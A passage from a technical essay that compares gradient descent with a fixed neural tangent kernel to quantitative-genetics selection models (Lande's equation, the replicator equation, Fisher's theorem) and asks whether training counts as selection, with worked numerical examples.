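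β = −S(z̄ − z*)

Here S is a matrix that depends on the width of the bell and on the spread of traits in the population. Writing d for the distance z̄ − z* turns Lande's equation into

Δd = −G S d

If G and S are constant, this is a step-by-step version of dr/dt = −K r, with GS in place of K.

*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews what happens when the environment changes suddenly and then stays the same. A single trait approaches its new optimum exponentially, because the selection gradient weakens as the population gets closer. With several traits, the population at first moves mainly along the combination of traits with the most genetic variation. The reduction in fitness from being away from the optimum shrinks as a sum of exponentials, as the training loss does.

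Suppose two traits each have genetic variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so that G is the same matrix as the first two-point kernel. Let S be 0.05 times the identity. The optimum for trait 1 suddenly rises by 2 units, while the optimum for trait 2 stays the same. At first β = (0.1, 0), so selection acts only on trait 1, but trait 2 also rises because the two are genetically correlated. By about generation 26, trait 2 is 0.68 units above its optimum and β is (0.043, −0.034). Selection now favors lower values of trait 2, although G and the fitness landscape have not changed since the optimum for trait 1 moved.

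Biologists distinguish a fixed fitness landscape from a fixed selection pressure. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of a songbird, compares several models of how body size changed. Its "constant selection" model applies the same selection every year. In its "fixed optimum" model, selection changes each year with the distance to the optimum. Training on squared error with a fixed kernel corresponds to the fixed optimum model.

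Selection stays constant if fitness rises exponentially with a trait, because the selection gradient is then the same whatever the population's trait values. The counterpart in training is a loss whose error signal does not depend on the size of the error. With absolute error, for example, each error signal is +1 or −1, so under a fixed kernel the outputs change at a constant rate until one of them reaches its target.

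A breeder can also hold selection constant by choosing the largest animals of each generation, so that the size needed to be chosen changes with the population. In the fish-breeding experiment *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, the selection gradients stayed constant throughout. In the line bred for large size, an extra millimetre raised relative fitness by 56% on average. As the title indicates, body size responded to selection in only one direction, so a constant selection gradient does not guarantee a matching response.

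### Metric and force

The resemblance between Lande's equation and gradient descent is part of a more general pattern. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of natural selection, or of almost any learning algorithm, as

Δθ = M F + b + ξ

The force F is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In Lande's equation, the metric is a covariance matrix and the force is the selection gradient. In plain gradient descent, the metric is the learning rate times the identity matrix, and the force is the negative gradient of the loss.

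For plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, Frank's metric is therefore constant in every network, lazy or not. The kernel appears only when we ask how the outputs move. With J again the matrix of gradients of the outputs, the force on the parameters is −Jᵀg/n, and the outputs move by

J M F = −(1/n) J M Jᵀ g

The blog Fruit of Preterition treats a network's parameters as a genome and its outputs as an organism's traits. If M is the covariance of mutations, then G = J M Jᵀ. If mutations are equally large and independent in all directions, G is the NTK, and the selection gradient is the negative of the error signal. M appears where the preconditioner P did in the discussion of learning order, so a genome in which some genes mutate more than others resembles a network trained with a preconditioned gradient.

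The split into metric and force comes from Frank, and the match between G and the kernel comes from the blog. Combining them gives two further conclusions, which rest on the equations rather than on either source. First, a constant M means a constant rule, while a constant J M Jᵀ means constant rates. Second, a lazy network trained on squared error corresponds to a population with a constant G and a fixed optimum, so the population's selection gradient changes.

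The match is imperfect when the distribution of traits is lopsided. According to *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment*, the equation for the average trait then has a second term, and selection pushes the average away from the thicker tail even if it is already at the optimum. The kernel equation has no such term, so a zero residual always means zero push.

A constant G, like a constant kernel, is an approximation. Kopp and Matuszewski note that many studies assume G is constant over the time span of interest, but in models where the optimum keeps moving, genetic variation increases in the direction of the movement. Under standard assumptions, it can rise as much as fourfold in large populations. This resembles kernel alignment, in which the kernel strengthens along the target.

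### The composition of the remaining error

A second comparison with biology applies to the residual shares. The squared error in component i shrinks at relative rate 2λ_i. The total squared error shrinks at relative rate 2λ̄, where λ̄ = Σ_i s_i λ_i is the average eigenvalue weighted by residual share. The share of component i changes at the difference between these rates:

ds_i/dt = −2 s_i (λ_i − λ̄)

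This is the replicator equation, which describes how the frequencies of competing types change in a population. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives its classical form, in which each type's frequency changes in proportion to itself and to the gap between that type's fitness and the average fitness. Here the types are components of the error, and component i has a constant fitness of −2λ_i.

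Multiplying each share's equation by λ_i and adding them up gives the change in the average:

dλ̄/dt = −2 Σ_i s_i (λ_i − λ̄)²

The sum is the variance of the eigenvalues, again weighted by residual share. In the biological version, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and another post on Fruit of Preterition summarizes, the rate of adaptation equals the variance in fitness. The same holds here, since the average fitness is −2λ̄ and the variance of −2λ_i is four times the variance of λ_i.

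For the three MNIST components, λ̄ falls from 0.0159 to 0.0009 in the first 100 steps. The loss falls at relative rate 2λ̄, so its decrease slows from 3.2% to 0.19% per step. By then, almost all the remaining error lies in two components with similar eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue variance is small and λ̄ is falling about 2,900 times more slowly than at the start.

A component with constant fitness can gain share and later lose it. The update shares obey the same equation, with the average eigenvalue weighted by update share. Component 2's update share, for example, rises until about t = 101, when this average drops below the component's constant eigenvalue, and then falls.

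*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) describes the replicator equation as gradient ascent on average fitness in a non-Euclidean geometry. Training on squared error with a fixed kernel therefore follows two gradients at once. The parameters move down the loss, and as a result the residual shares move towards components with smaller and smaller eigenvalues.

The comparison with selection is easy to misread, because the part that "survives" is error the network has not yet fitted. The fittest component in this sense is the one that training removes most slowly. A constant dose of antibiotic is a closer biological analogy, since it kills the susceptible strains first and leaves a smaller population made up mostly of resistant ones. The replicator equation describes the changing mix of remaining error, but not competition among learned features for a place in the final model.

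The fitness values also stay constant only under squared-error loss, because under cross-entropy loss, error can pass from one component to another, somewhat as mutation turns one type into another.

### Does gradient descent select?

Some researchers object to the word "selection" because selection acts on a population of variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent trains a single network, with no pool of candidates to accept or reject.

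*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) points out that selection has nothing to act on if all members of a population have the same traits. A single network learns without such variation. Its kernel describes how its outputs would change if its parameters moved, not how existing networks differ.

In reply, others suggest viewing gradient descent as selecting, from all possible small steps, the one that lowers the loss fastest. An informal model supports this. In the model, a parent has two offspring with tiny random mutations, equally likely in every direction, and the fitter offspring is more likely to survive. On average, the lineage moves along the fitness gradient.

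Critics answer that the average change could hardly go in any other direction, because nothing else in the model singles one out. The randomness also differs. In small-batch training, the same examples affect many parameters, so the random parts of those parameters' updates can be strongly correlated, while the mutations in the model are not correlated in this way. The model therefore shows that the two processes have the same average direction, but not that they are equivalent.

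Frank gives a more general reason for ignoring the difference. How a population's average moves depends only on the metric, force, bias and noise, so the same law can describe a single parameter vector. This is a good reason to use the same equation for both, but a single vector still lacks the variants found in a population.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law can classify an algorithm's parts without showing whether any evolutionary process would produce that algorithm. Grimmer starts instead from an asexual population with random mutations and derives the rule for a lineage whose genotypes have a small spread V:

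new average = old average + V × (gradient of log fitness)

The spread, V, acts as both a learning rate and a preconditioner. In a lineage that starts from one individual, V is zero, so the average does not move in the first generation. Mutation then adds a variance of μ² in each generation, so the steps get longer even if the slope stays the same. To keep V constant, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the lineage in each generation, which adds random drift with variance μ² to the average. With this noise, ordinary gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving lineage, as does Adam with a modified momentum term.

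This is the strongest case for describing gradient descent as selection, because it identifies a population that would behave the same way. However, a training run can follow the same equation without containing that population's variants.

Another difference is that selection uses up variation, an effect that Grimmer's fuller equations include. Near a simple fitness peak with no mutation, V shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so the distance falls like 1/t instead of exponentially. A population needs new mutations to keep up an exponential approach, whereas a lazy network's kernel stays constant without anything to replenish it.

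Something closer to selection may happen inside some networks. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. These networks can represent numbers as points on circles, each with a different frequency. Many circles were present at the start of training, but only a few survived. Frequencies with a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient were more likely to survive. More frequencies survived when the network had a larger embedding, which fits the idea that they compete for limited room.

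A fixed kernel with squared error can't produce this kind of competition, because its components don't interact.

### What the kernel and the residual predict

Does knowing K and the present residual suffice to predict all later emphasis? With squared error, gradient flow, unchanging data and a fixed kernel, it does. After a further time τ,

r(t + τ) = e^(−Kτ) r(t)

and all the later residual shares and update shares follow from this. It makes no difference how long training has already lasted or how the network reached its present state.

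The best argument for calling the selection pressure fixed is that the training law depends on the current state, not on how long training has run. But this is true of any network trained by gradient flow on unchanging data, because its current parameters determine the rest of training. If the kernel is also fixed, the current residual is enough to determine how the outputs at the training points change, so we don't need to know the parameters.

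Networks with changing kernels show how much this adds. Take the pair of two-weight networks from the previous section, with output w_1 w_2 x_1 + w_3 w_4 x_2, and consider two versions of it:

| | Weights of first pair | First target | Weights of second pair | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Version 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.707 and 0 | 0.5 |

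Both versions start with a kernel of 0.5 times the identity and a residual of −0.5 on each example. If the kernel stayed fixed, each example would always account for half of the squared error. This happens in version 1 because the two pairs are identical. In version 2, the kernel entry for the first pair starts growing immediately, while the entry for the second pair initially doesn't change. By t = 2, the second example accounts for 79% of the remaining squared error. The initial kernel and residual are therefore not enough to predict the emphasis.

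Fruit of Preterition shows that, in the general case, the kernel changes at a rate that depends on the residual and on the curvature of the map from parameters to outputs.

The argument for a moving pressure is that the relative benefit of correcting each component changes during training. When the three MNIST components start with equal errors, equal small corrections along any of them lower the loss by the same amount. After 100 steps, a correction along component 2 or 3 lowers it about 90 times as much as an equal correction along component 1. We can predict this change in advance, but it is still a change. The selection gradient in the two-trait example was just as predictable from the first generation, and biologists would still say that selection on trait 2 had changed.

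The prediction depends on the residual as well as K. It is therefore more accurate to say that the rule and the rates are fixed but the push changes than to call the selection pressure fixed.

Cross-entropy passes the same test, although its components interact. With two classes, the error signal g_j on an example determines both the example's label and predicted probability, so the diagonal entries of D are |g_j|(1 − |g_j|). A fixed K and the current error signal therefore determine all later error signals, though calculating them usually requires numerical integration.

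Other changes to training require more information to determine the next step. Adam's next step depends on its running averages of past gradients, and a learning-rate schedule makes the update rule itself depend on the step number.

The objection that "selection" is the wrong word still stands. The formula predicts the later emphasis from K and r without referring to variants or survivors, so we lose no predictions by dropping the word. Keeping it can also encourage a mistake. In AI alignment, people sometimes argue that training exerts selection pressure towards a certain kind of model because such a model would score well. Critics reply that training may have no path to that model, depending on which models are nearby in parameter space.

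With a fixed kernel, the critics' point holds exactly. For example, a ReLU network without biases never learns a wave of frequency 3 on the circle, however much that would lower its loss.
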